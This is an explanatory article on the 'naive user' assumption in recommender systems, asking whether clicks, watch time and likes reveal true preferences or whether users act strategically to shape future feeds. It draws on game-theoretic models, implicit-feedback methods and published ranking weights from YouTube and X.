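# The naive user in recommender systems: treating immediate behaviour as true preference

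## What the naive user model assumes

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalogue too large to browse. These might be a song on a streaming service, a video in a feed, or the products at the top of a shop's page. To pick well, the system needs to estimate what the person likes. Few people will fill in a form about their preferences, so the system learns from how people use the service. TikTok (2023) explains that such systems take into account user preferences "as expressed through interactions with the app", for example by posting a comment or following an account.

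Most research on recommender systems assumes that interactions express preferences. It relies on a simple model of the person, the naive user (sometimes called "myopic"), who responds to each item with whatever action benefits them most at that moment and ignores how the action will affect later recommendations. If users are like this, a platform can infer their preferences from their behaviour. Some critics argue that people act partly to shape what they will see next. Others argue that momentary choices misrepresent what people value even when nobody is planning ahead.

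### The loop and its signals

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes recommendation as a repeated game between a platform and one user. In each round, the platform shows an item, the user responds (clicks, skips, watches for forty seconds), both receive a payoff, and the platform updates its estimate of the user before choosing the next item. The estimate assigns a probability to each of several user models, which are hypotheses about how this user responds to each item.

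In the running example, the platform has three user models: a person who watches only horror, a person who watches only comedy, and a person who watches both. Nobody clicks on everything, so suppose each model assumes that users ignore one in ten films of a kind they like, and that the platform starts by giving the three models equal probability. One click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model and leaves the other two at one half each. If the platform then shows a horror film and the user ignores it, the probability of the comedy-only model rises to about 91%, because a fan of both would have ignored that film only one time in ten. The platform will then probably pick a comedy next.

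Two small actions have changed the feed, which now limits what the user can click on next. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, describe how this loop works: users' choices shape the data that recommenders train on, and the trained recommenders influence later choices. Recommendations can account for a large share of those choices. In *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of eleven months of records from a million users of the Yandex.Music streaming service, 49% of the 4.65 billion listens came from recommendations rather than from tracks users found themselves.

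The loop uses two kinds of signal. Implicit feedback is a by-product of use, such as clicks, skips, purchases and dwell time (how long a user stays on an item). Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose, such as a like, a dislike, a star rating or a press of the "not interested" button. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, which is that implicit feedback is much more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. A click may be a slip, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never touched an item may never have seen it. Explicit feedback is scarce in the Yandex data, which contain 89 million likes and 11.6 million dislikes, or one of either for every 46 listens.

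Platforms can combine implicit behaviour with explicit feedback. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the ranking code of the social network X predicts the probability of 15 actions for every candidate post. These include clicks and dwell time, as well as favourites, blocks and "not interested".

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is a bit blurry. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) count likes as implicit and add a category of "intentional implicit feedback" for actions such as skipping a video quickly to teach the algorithm something. Ploshkin and colleagues count a like as explicit because the user gives it on purpose, and "explicit" has that meaning from here on.

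### Two decision rules

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give the naive user an exact form. Let $Z$ be the item on the screen, $B$ a possible behaviour, and $U(B, Z)$ the immediate utility, meaning what the user gains from this item and this action alone. The naive policy is

$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z) = \arg\max_{B} \; U(B, Z),$$

which is to say: among all available actions, take the one with the highest $U$. The strategic user has the same $U$ but adds it up over $T$ rounds, and chooses a whole policy $\pi$ (a rule for responding to any item) to make the expected total as large as possible:

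$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right].$$

The algorithm enters through the expectation, because it determines how each later item $Z_2, Z_3, \dots$ depends on the user's responses to earlier ones. The expectation uses the algorithm as the user imagines it, since Cen and colleagues define the strategic policy relative to the user's belief about how recommendations work. That belief may be quite wrong.

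If $T = 1$, the two rules coincide. The sum then has a single term, $U(B_1, Z_1)$, and the user can't change $Z_1$ because it is already on the screen. The user can only choose the $B_1$ with the highest immediate utility, which is the naive policy. Any gap between the two kinds of user therefore comes from the second round onwards. Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is in practice. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that strategic behaviour by users will be "relatively limited".

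Taken literally, the naive policy is too rigid for real data, because people faced with the same options twice do not always choose the same way. Applied work mostly uses a softer version in which the probability of a choice rises with its utility. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, explain the construction. An option's total utility is a fixed part $V$ plus a random error, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option $j$ comes out as

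$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

This is the multinomial logit, or softmax, which *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) describes as a widely used model of choice in both machine learning and economics. With two options worth 3 and 1, the user chooses the better one 88.1% of the time. If a third option worth 2 is added, the first two are chosen 66.5% and 9.0% of the time, and the third 24.5%. The ratio between the first two stays at about 7.4 to 1 whatever else is on offer, which is a known weakness because real choices often break this pattern. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) uses a variant in which the user can also choose nothing, which suits feeds where people mostly scroll past.

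Barlacchi and colleagues divide every utility by a "temperature" before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.5, the better of the two original options is chosen 98.2% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, that share approaches 100%, which brings back the naive policy.

The logit model adds noise to the user's choices. As long as $V$ contains only the value of the present choice, a logit user still has no foresight and so is still naive, though less consistent. The shape of the noise also matters. In Krause and Oosterhuis's experiments on synthetic data, existing methods recovered preferences reliably only when the assumed choice model matched the one that generated the choices.

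### Three claims in one

To say that users are naive, in the way the research literature does, is to make three claims together:

1. Users take the action with the highest immediate utility.
2. A user's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. This is the exogeneity assumption.
3. The resulting behaviour is the user's true preference, that is, the underlying valuation of content that the platform cannot observe.

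The first two claims are easy to conflate because the formula for the naive policy does not include the algorithm. As long as $U$ stays fixed, a user who maximises immediate utility will respond to an item in the same way whichever algorithm served it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the example of a skipped video on YouTube. Under exogeneity, the user would have skipped it under any algorithm, so YouTube can attribute the skip to taste. The same assumption allows counterfactual prediction, which uses data gathered under one algorithm to estimate what would happen under another. Cen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that platforms typically assume users follow the naive policy and call it the user's "ground-truth" behaviour, a term that almost implies the third claim.

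None of the three claims holds for a strategic user. Someone who ignores a song she enjoys because she fears hearing too many like it gives up immediate utility, does so because of the algorithm, and leaves a record that understates how much she likes the song. Each claim can also fail while the other two hold.

A person's clicks can match what she values even when she isn't maximising immediate utility. For example, she might refuse on principle to open celebrity gossip that she would enjoy for a minute, because she doesn't think it worth her time. She follows this rule on every platform and under every algorithm.

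Exogeneity can fail without any planning if recommendations change people's tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) reviews evidence that repeated exposure to certain content can lead users to adopt extreme opinions. Such a user may take the best action at every moment, and each click may accurately reflect what she wants at the time. But what she wants depends partly on what the algorithm showed her last month. The recommendations have changed $U$ in the formula, so a different algorithm would have received different responses to the same items.

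Behaviour can also misrepresent true preference when the user isn't trying to influence the algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warns that ranking posts by implicit signals such as dwell time will amplify trashy content that people "can't help rubbernecking". Someone who stops to stare at such a post would do so under any algorithm, and may later wish it had never appeared. Cen and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one they study because it arises from a conflict within the user rather than from her understanding of the algorithm.

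Their model uses the function $U$ both for what the user gets out of the moment and for what she truly prefers, so a naive user cannot misstate her preferences, except where two actions tie. Asking whether she misstates them requires separating those two quantities.

### The cat video

Cen and colleagues illustrate strategic behaviour with a user who would enjoy a cat video but expects that showing interest will bring nothing but cat videos afterwards. As a made-up example, suppose clicking is worth 1 to her now and not clicking is worth 0. If she clicks, later items in her feed will be worth 0.4 each. If she doesn't, they will be worth 0.6 each, as before. Clicking therefore gains her 1 now but loses her 0.2 on each later item, so not clicking is better for her if she will see more than five of them.

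Over 10 rounds, clicking yields $1 + 9 \times 0.4 = 4.6$ and abstaining yields $0 + 9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$. The naive user still clicks, because 1 is more than 0, and ends up 0.8 worse off. Clicking yields 0.2 less than abstaining in each later round, so five later rounds cancel the initial gain of 1. The totals are equal at $T = 6$ rounds (3 each), and abstaining is better only when $T$ is larger.

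In general, write $g$ for the present gain from clicking, $h$ for the value per round of the feed she keeps by abstaining, and $l$ for the value per round of the feed she gets by clicking. The strategic user abstains when the future loss exceeds the present gain:

$$(T - 1)(h - l) > g.$$

The expected loss also depends on how likely she thinks it is that the click will make her feed worse. If she puts the chance at only 50%, the expected loss per round drops to 0.1, and abstaining leaves her better off only beyond 11 rounds.

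A single cat video is worth 1 here, while a feed of them averages 0.4. Boredom can't explain the difference in this model because, as Cen and colleagues point out, $U$ depends on one item and one action at a time, so it does not capture a taste for variety. The other cat videos must therefore be worse videos to this user.

A published result has the same structure. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies a user offered tempting items worth $r(a)$ and more rewarding ones worth $r(b)$, on a platform that shows the tempting kind by default because other users' behaviour favours it. His user has no fixed number of rounds. She discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, which gives her an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. She turns the tempting items down only if that horizon is longer than

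$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}.$$

This is the cat-video inequality with $g = l = r(a)$ and $h = r(b)$, meaning that the tempting item in front of the user is worth exactly as much as the ones that would follow it. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold is 3 steps. The threshold grows without limit as the two values approach each other, so the user needs the most patience to steer the feed when steering gains her the least per round.

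### When two actions pay the same

So far, the cat-lover could keep her feed only by skipping the video. Now suppose she believes, as in a variation that Cen and colleagues discuss, that the platform tracks likes but not viewing time. She can then watch the video without liking it, and she loses nothing by withholding the like. Her total is $1 + 9 \times 0.6 = 6.4$, which is higher than under either earlier plan.

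Cen and colleagues allow that listening to a song for 50 seconds and pressing "like" may give a user exactly the same payoff as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "dislike", because the button does not change how the song sounds. When actions tie for the highest immediate utility, the naive policy does not determine which one the user takes, so it cannot predict whether a user will press "like" if doing so has no immediate payoff.

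In the 2023 paper, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry break ties by having the naive user pick at random, with equal chances, among the tied actions. This is mathematically harmless, but it can't be right as a description of explicit feedback. If the buttons had no immediate payoff, listeners would press like and dislike equally often, whatever the song, and the presses would carry no information. In the Yandex data, likes outnumber dislikes by nearly eight to one, and most listens end with neither. Subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff for the effort of pressing doesn't help, because a naive user would then never press either button.

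In *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, Harper, Li and colleagues modelled why people rate films on the site MovieLens. In their model, users get better recommendations and enjoy rating, but rating takes time. A user who rates for fun is still naive, because the fun is immediate. A user who rates to get better recommendations later is strategic, even if the rating takes no effort.

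Harper and colleagues fitted the model to survey answers and site records from about 350 users. Users' fun scores clearly predicted how many ratings they gave, while the estimated benefit from recommendations had a positive but statistically insignificant effect. This favours the naive reading only slightly. The benefit was hard to measure because many respondents refused to put a money value on a free service. The sample also consisted largely of enthusiasts, with a median of 556 ratings.

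The same ambiguity applies to any test that counts likes, including Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment. A user who presses the like button more often after hearing that it matters is responding to the algorithm, which violates exogeneity, but she may not have given up any immediate utility to do so.

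## Why platforms read immediate behaviour as preference

A platform's log records events, such as a user watching 41 seconds of a video shown in the third slot. To turn these events into a ranked feed, engineers convert each one into a label, the number a model learns to predict. They train the model on many labels, use it to score candidate items for each user, and show the items with the highest scores. Engineers do most of the interpretation when they choose the label, for example by deciding that 41 seconds counts as a success, and the remaining steps are mostly arithmetic.

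### Television viewing as a label

In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, worked out a way to do this when users never rate anything. Their data came from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, which logged every change of channel. For each user $u$ and programme $i$ they had a number $r_{ui}$, which is how many times the user watched the programme, with fractions for partial viewings. They split it into two numbers:

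$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{ui} = 1 + 40\,r_{ui}.$$

Here $p_{ui}$ is a yes-or-no guess about whether the user likes the programme, and $c_{ui}$ is the confidence in that guess. Watching 70% of a show gives a preference of 1 with a confidence of 29. Watching it twice raises the confidence to 81 but leaves the preference at 1. A show the user never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1, because she may never have heard of it. Hu and colleagues did not want more viewing to mean more liking, since a person may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely quite likes every week.

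The model gives each user a list of numbers $x_u$ and each programme a list $y_i$ of the same length, typically between 20 and 200. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted preference, $x_u^T y_i$. (An entry might roughly correspond to "reality show", though nobody labels them.) Training looks for the lists that minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u^T y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\right),$$

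where the second term penalises large entries so that the model does not simply memorise the data. The confidence multiplies the squared error, so a wrong prediction about a twice-watched show costs 81 times as much as an equally wrong one about an unwatched show. If the programme lists stay fixed, an exact formula gives the best user lists, and the reverse is also true. The computer therefore alternates between the two, usually for about ten rounds, and then recommends the available programmes with the highest predicted preference.

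Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing and tested it on the following week, leaving out from the test any shows that the same set-top box had already played. They measured the average position of the programmes people watched in the ranked list, where 0% is the top and random guessing gives 50%. Ranking by popularity scored 16.46%, and the best version of their model scored 8.35%.

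The most literal reading of behaviour treats twice the viewing as twice the preference, and it did worst. With 100 numbers per list, training directly on the amount of viewing scored 13.40%, where lower is better. Training on the yes-or-no label alone scored 10.49%, and adding the confidence weights lowered the score to 8.56%.

This is good evidence that past viewing predicts later viewing, but it doesn't show whether people were glad of what they watched. Hu and colleagues concede that their test falls short of a recommender's purpose, which is to point people to things they would not have found otherwise. The setting also favoured the naive model. People choosing from a broadcast schedule in 2008 had little reason to think about what an algorithm would learn from a channel change, so the data barely tested claims about whether users plan their behaviour around the algorithm.

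### Weighting clicks by watch time

Clicks are a flawed label for video because a misleading thumbnail can attract a click that the user regrets within seconds. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube addressed this. One neural network narrows the catalogue to a few hundred videos, and a second ranks them. The second network is trained on impressions, which are occasions when a user saw a video's thumbnail. Each impression is labelled by whether the user clicked. Clicked impressions are weighted in proportion to how long the user then watched, while unclicked impressions each get a weight of one.

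The trick is that a model trained this way ends up estimating watch time. Take $N$ impressions that look alike to the model, of which $k$ led to a click, with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$. The model assigns them all a single click probability $q$, and weighted logistic regression chooses the $q$ that maximises

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i\right)\ln q + (N-k)\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds

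$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}.$$

The average watch time per impression is $\sum_i T_i / N$, so the two differ only in the denominator. When clicks are rare, $N-k$ is close to $N$ and the odds nearly equal the average. Two invented videos show how close:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 40 | 20 |
| Average watch time after a click | 60 s | 300 s |
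| Total watch time | 2,400 s | 6,000 s |
| Weighted odds | 2,400 / 960 = 2.50 | 6,000 / 980 = 6.12 |
| Watch time per impression | 2.40 s | 6.00 s |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, while ranking by the weighted odds puts B first. The odds overstate watch time by about 4% for A and 2% for B, which hardly matters for ranking. But if users clicked on half of all impressions and watched for 12 seconds each time, the true average would be 6 seconds and the odds would be 12. In a feed that plays every video automatically, there are no unclicked impressions, so the formula divides by zero. Engineers have nevertheless applied the method to short video, and BestHub's *Boosting Short Video Recommendations with Multi‑Objective Weighted Logistic Regression* notes that the approximation works when clicks are sparse.

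YouTube ranked videos by a slightly modified form of watch time. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the original paper, which describes the ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". Engineers keep adjusting this objective after live tests.

A platform that replaces clicks with watch time is still inferring preference from behaviour. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), who work at the streaming service Tubi, make this inference openly in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*. They write that a video service should guide users to "discover their true interests, leading to increased watch time", and add that longer watch time brings in more revenue. That revenue gives a company a reason to favour watch time as a label, but it may still be a reasonable measure of preference.

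### What platforms predict and weight now

The best view of current practice comes from X's ranking code. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities of each action:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a).$$

In August 2026 the company also released the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, counts about 60 predictions per post, up from 15 in an earlier release. A reply had a weight of 5, and each second of dwell time had a weight of 0.004. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick went through the new release with an AI model's help and found that some of the weights had changed by early December.

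| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and reports are very rare, so the weights are less extreme than they look. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of "not interested" and 8 seconds of dwell time. With the August weights, these contribute 0.05, 0.05, −0.043 and 0.032, for a total of about 0.089. If the chance of "not interested" rises to just 0.2%, the post's score falls by about half, to 0.046.

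The model learns the probabilities from logs, while the weights are constants in a configuration file. So even if behaviour were a perfect record of preference, somebody at X would still have to decide how many likes a reply is worth. According to code comments cited in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights partly make up for some actions being rarer than others, so they can't be a pure measure of what readers value. Bookmarking a post is about as clear a sign as a reader can give that she wants to keep it, but Mick found that it adds nothing to the post's score. Mick also reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown. It has grown in points, but measured in likes it fell from about 86 in August to about 79 in December, because the weight of a like rose faster.

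X's formula has also moved towards implicit feedback. The company, then called Twitter, published its ranking code in 2023. A like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time that the formula appeared to leave out implicit actions such as dwelling on a post. The formula now includes dwell time, with a small weight. In the example above, 8 seconds of looking contributes as much as a 6.4% chance of a like.

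In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré describes the goal as long-term user value, judged by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. He adds that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most* quotes YouTube's explanation that the mix of signals varies by person and device. Likes and dislikes may count for more on a phone than on a television because they are easier to press. An engineer who weights signals this way considers how much effort an action takes before deciding what it means.

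Meta and TikTok appear to combine signals in much the same way. In January 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the signals that matter most there are watch time, likes and sends (sharing a post by direct message). Facebook introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics quotes a comment that Twitter's 2023 formula is very similar to it. The best-known TikTok formula comes from an internal document that the *New York Times* described in 2021. The formula took the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time, multiplied each by a value, and added the results.

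### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before anyone built a recommender system. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices instead of on utility, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A to B. Samuelson required only that she be consistent, meaning that she never buys B when she could have afforded A. Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement to chains of choices in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite set of purchases passes a test of this kind, a person maximising a fixed utility function could have made all of them. An analyst who sees consistent choices can therefore predict new ones without asking the shopper anything.

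Feeds have no prices, but the time people spend on an item gives similar evidence of how much they value it. Someone who watches a video for five minutes gives up five minutes of everything else she might have done, whereas she can tell a survey that she loves documentaries without spending any time watching them. Behavioural data is also much more plentiful than deliberate answers, as the Yandex.Music data showed. The set-top boxes in Hu and colleagues' data produced about 32 million records of a user watching a programme, or more than a hundred per box in four weeks, and viewers only had to watch television. A platform that relied on deliberate answers would know very little about most of its users and nothing about many.

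Samuelson's theory applies even if users are not naive. When the cat-lover from the earlier example turns down a cat video, she is choosing to keep her current feed rather than watch the video and get a feed full of cats. Her choice correctly reveals that preference, but the platform wrongly records it as a choice between a cat video and no cat video. The economic defence therefore depends on the extra premise that the options in the log are the ones the user thought she had. This premise holds if users ignore the future.

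### How far one click moves a feed

Users have good reason to ignore the future if a single action hardly affects it. In the earlier example, one click had a very large effect, lowering the value of every later item from 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose instead that the platform has recorded 500 past actions for this user and shows cat videos in proportion to their share of those actions. One more click raises that share by at most 0.2 percentage points. Over the next 100 items, she can expect at most a fifth of an extra cat video, which lowers the total value to her by at most 0.04, while the click gives her 1 immediately.

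Platforms often give recent behaviour more weight, but the effect of one click is still small. If only the last 20 actions count, the click raises the share of cat videos by up to five percentage points, but only for about 20 items. That comes to roughly one extra cat video and a loss of about 0.2, as long as she doesn't click on the extra one too. The naive choice would be wrong in this kind of system only if a user disliked the consequences of a click far more than she enjoyed the video.

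Economists make a similar argument about large markets, where one buyer cannot move the price and so may as well take it as given. Personalisation weakens the analogy because a user's behaviour affects how the system represents her. In Hu and colleagues' method, one household's viewing barely changes the programme lists, which depend on all 300,000 boxes. But with those lists fixed, a user's own list $x_u$ depends only on her own viewing record. X's system works similarly to some degree, since *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes each viewer's representation as a mixture of a learned profile and recent interactions.

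The argument also fails at cold start. In the running example, one click and one ignored film were enough to make the platform fairly sure that the user watched only comedy. A new user who understands this has good reason to be careful with her first few clicks. Experienced users may also have reason to be careful if the platform always shows the highest-scoring item. When two genres are nearly tied, a small change in the estimates can change which one the platform shows.

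The small influence each user has on her feed is a better reason to trust watch time as a label than to trust likes. A user who skips a video she would enjoy gives up that enjoyment, and a small influence on the feed can't justify the loss. Pressing or withholding a like takes almost no effort, so even a small influence is enough reason to do it strategically. This is slightly awkward for platforms, because a like looks like the more deliberate statement of preference.

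*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google Research, is the most prominent statement of the view that planning by users is a secondary problem. It treats a recommender as one part of an economy that also includes creators, vendors and advertisers, and argues that platforms should design for everyone's incentives. It describes content providers as more likely than users to behave strategically, and concentrates on them when discussing strategic behaviour. That priority seems sensible, because a creator's income can depend on the algorithm, while a viewer who doesn't manage her feed loses a few minutes to a dull video.

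The same paper only partly supports the naive model. Boutilier and his co-authors expect little planning from users, but they do not treat the immediate response to an item as the full measure of its value. The paper opens with a simplified recommender that equates a user's "affinity" for an item with her utility, and then rejects the simplification. One reason is that people do not get their utility from a single item, so a model has to reflect their long-term engagement with the system. Another is that a platform that ignores its participants' incentives is unlikely to reach its own goals.

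### Predicting a new algorithm from old logs

Exogeneity would also let a company make counterfactual predictions from its old logs. Suppose the old algorithm filled 80% of slots with horror films and 20% with comedies, and users clicked on 5% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies, for an overall click rate of 6%. If the click rate for each genre didn't depend on the algorithm, the company could predict an overall rate of 7.5% for a new algorithm that showed equal numbers of each.

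To predict the new algorithm's click rate, an analyst reweights the old log. Each horror impression counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times, because the new algorithm would show fewer of them, and each comedy impression counts $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times. The weighted clicks total $400 \times 0.625 + 200 \times 2.5 = 750$, for a predicted rate of 7.5%. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, works for any new algorithm as long as the old one showed every relevant item at least occasionally. A team can use it to compare hundreds of candidate algorithms in the time one live test would take.

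The calculation assumes that users will still click on 10% of comedies when they see more of them. If they click on only 8% because they are warier of prompting more comedy recommendations, the true rate will be 6.5%, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the old log. A formal proof, covered with the rival view, shows that logs mislead when users are strategic. Platforms have a strong financial reason to want the exogeneity assumption to be true, but that isn't evidence for it.

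Users can also break the assumption without planning or changing their tastes. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) describe a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would have ranked highest and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It only asked the user about films from the second, which drew attention to them without endorsing them, and it did neither for the third.

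Users watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither highlighted nor recommended. Highlighting a film without recommending it raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8. Aridor and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to information. A recommendation moved people's expectations of a film towards the site's prediction, especially when they had been unsure about it, and made them more likely to open the film's page. People were thus responding to the site's recommendation as well as to the film. They would probably respond less to the same film if it were recommended by a site they had learned to distrust, in which case behaviour logged under one algorithm would not reliably predict behaviour under another.

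Platforms use live tests as well as logs. YouTube tunes its ranking objective with live A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. These tests measure how people respond to the new algorithm, so they need no assumption that old responses will carry over. But they capture users' planning only in part. Nobody tells the test group that the algorithm has changed, and if users need weeks to notice and adapt, a short test will end before they do.

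### Do platforms call it "ground truth"?

Cen and colleagues give no source for their claim that platforms call naive behaviour "ground-truth", and engineers' own publications mostly suggest otherwise. Hu and colleagues warn that "we can only guess [users'] preferences and true motives", and add that a viewer whose television is on may be asleep. According to the 2016 YouTube paper, the company rarely obtains the ground truth about user satisfaction and has to model noisy implicit signals instead. del Río's (2016) lecture slides on that paper list noise among the main difficulties, alongside scale and freshness. Beaupré told an interviewer, when discussing watch time, that "we don't want to just assume that all time is valuable".

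"Ground truth" also has a narrower meaning in machine learning, where it is whatever label engineers score a prediction against. In this sense, a click is the ground truth about whether the user clicked. It is a mistake to treat such a label as the ground truth about what she likes, and Zheng and colleagues come close to doing so when they move from "true interests" to watch time.

The claim that platforms read immediate behaviour as preference is too strong as an account of what they say, but much more accurate as a description of how their systems work. An engineer may doubt that a skip means dislike, but if the training data record every skip as a zero and include nothing else to explain it, the model will learn to predict that the user dislikes such items. The engineer's doubt affects the model only if it leads to a different label or a correction.

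### Corrections for rank, inattention and regret

The oldest correction deals with rank. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so a click depends partly on where an item appeared. The usual model separates the two causes:

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = P(\text{user looks at rank } k) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{user looks}).$$

Suppose users always look at the first slot but look at the fifth only a quarter of the time. An item with an 8% click rate in the first slot appeals to 8% of the users who see it, while an item with a 3% click rate in the fifth slot appeals to 12%, so the item in the fifth slot should rank higher. Platforms can estimate how often users look at each slot by occasionally swapping items at random. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system that corrects for an item's position by feeding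 it into a small side network during training. The system leaves the position blank when it ranks new videos, so that the main network's predictions reflect the video more than its slot.

Hu and colleagues corrected viewing records for inattention. A television often stays on the same channel for hours, and the viewer probably chose only the first show. The researchers therefore gave less weight to later shows watched without changing the channel, cutting the third show's weight by half and the fifth's to almost nothing. When they tested the model, they also didn't count a programme as a success if the viewer had watched less than half of it.

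Some platforms use satisfaction surveys to account for regret. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explained that the company asks some users to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Facebook announced in 2019 that it was asking users whether posts had been worth their time, and using the answers to predict which other posts people would find worthwhile. X can also show a survey in the twelfth slot of its feed, but the score that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes is built from predicted actions.

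None of these methods corrects for planning by users. Rank correction adjusts for whether the user saw an item. If she saw the cat video and deliberately skipped it, the correction makes her skip look like stronger evidence that she dislikes cat videos. A survey about watched videos doesn't cover the ones she avoided. It might identify a video she played only to influence her recommendations, but if she suspects that her ratings shape the feed, she can plan those too.

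Two existing features help a little, though neither was designed for this purpose. Hu and colleagues treat a skipped item as weak evidence, with a confidence of 1. If a viewer avoids a show she would like, the system can still infer her taste from similar shows she watched. Playing a show just to influence recommendations does more damage, because a single full viewing has a confidence of 41. X limits repetition in the feed by reducing the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, and a further step penalises posts that are too similar to others. A user who trusts these limits has less reason to avoid clicking.

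X acts against strategic behaviour by people who write posts. In November 2026 it added labels for posts written to attract replies, shares or clicks. Mick quotes its rule that predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post labelled as seeking replies. He thinks the rule is probably already in force, although the final switch that turns it on is not in the public code. This fits Boutilier and his co-authors' expectation that creators are the main group to monitor for strategic behaviour. Creators may also be easier to catch, because their requests for replies are visible in the text of their posts.

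An ordinary log records the same skip whether a user passes over a cat video to protect her feed or out of boredom. Cen and colleagues argue that platforms cannot easily tell how much of a user's behaviour comes from her opinion of the content and how much from her understanding of the algorithm, because they observe only the combination and keep training on it. Platforms may have unpublished methods for separating the two.

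## The view that users act to shape their future feed

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen and colleagues analyse mathematically how users' planning affects a platform. They find that this planning can help a platform that keeps its algorithm fixed, but can badly mislead one that uses its logs to decide on a change.

### The order of moves

The game adds an order of moves to the feedback loop described earlier. Before the first round, the platform commits to an algorithm $p$ and a finite set of user models. The algorithm turns the platform's current belief about the user into a probability of showing each item. The user knows the algorithm and the set of models. She then chooses a rule $q$, which gives the probability of each behaviour in response to each item, and follows it in every round.

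After each response, the platform updates its belief. If $\mu_t(\hat q_i)$ is the probability it assigns to user model $\hat q_i$ in round $t$, and the user has just responded to item $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat q_i) = \frac{\mu_t(\hat q_i)\,\hat q_i(B_t \mid Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(\hat q_j)\,\hat q_j(B_t \mid Z_t)}.$$

The platform multiplies each model's probability by the chance that model assigned to the user's latest action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

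The platform's set of models may not contain the user's actual rule, in which case the platform is "misspecified". Its belief then usually settles on the model closest to her behaviour. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of each response's true probability to its probability under the model. Cen and colleagues take this result from the economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii, whose method repeatedly eliminates any model that fits worse than some other model under every belief the platform could still hold. If several models survive, the belief may settle on any of them or keep moving between them.

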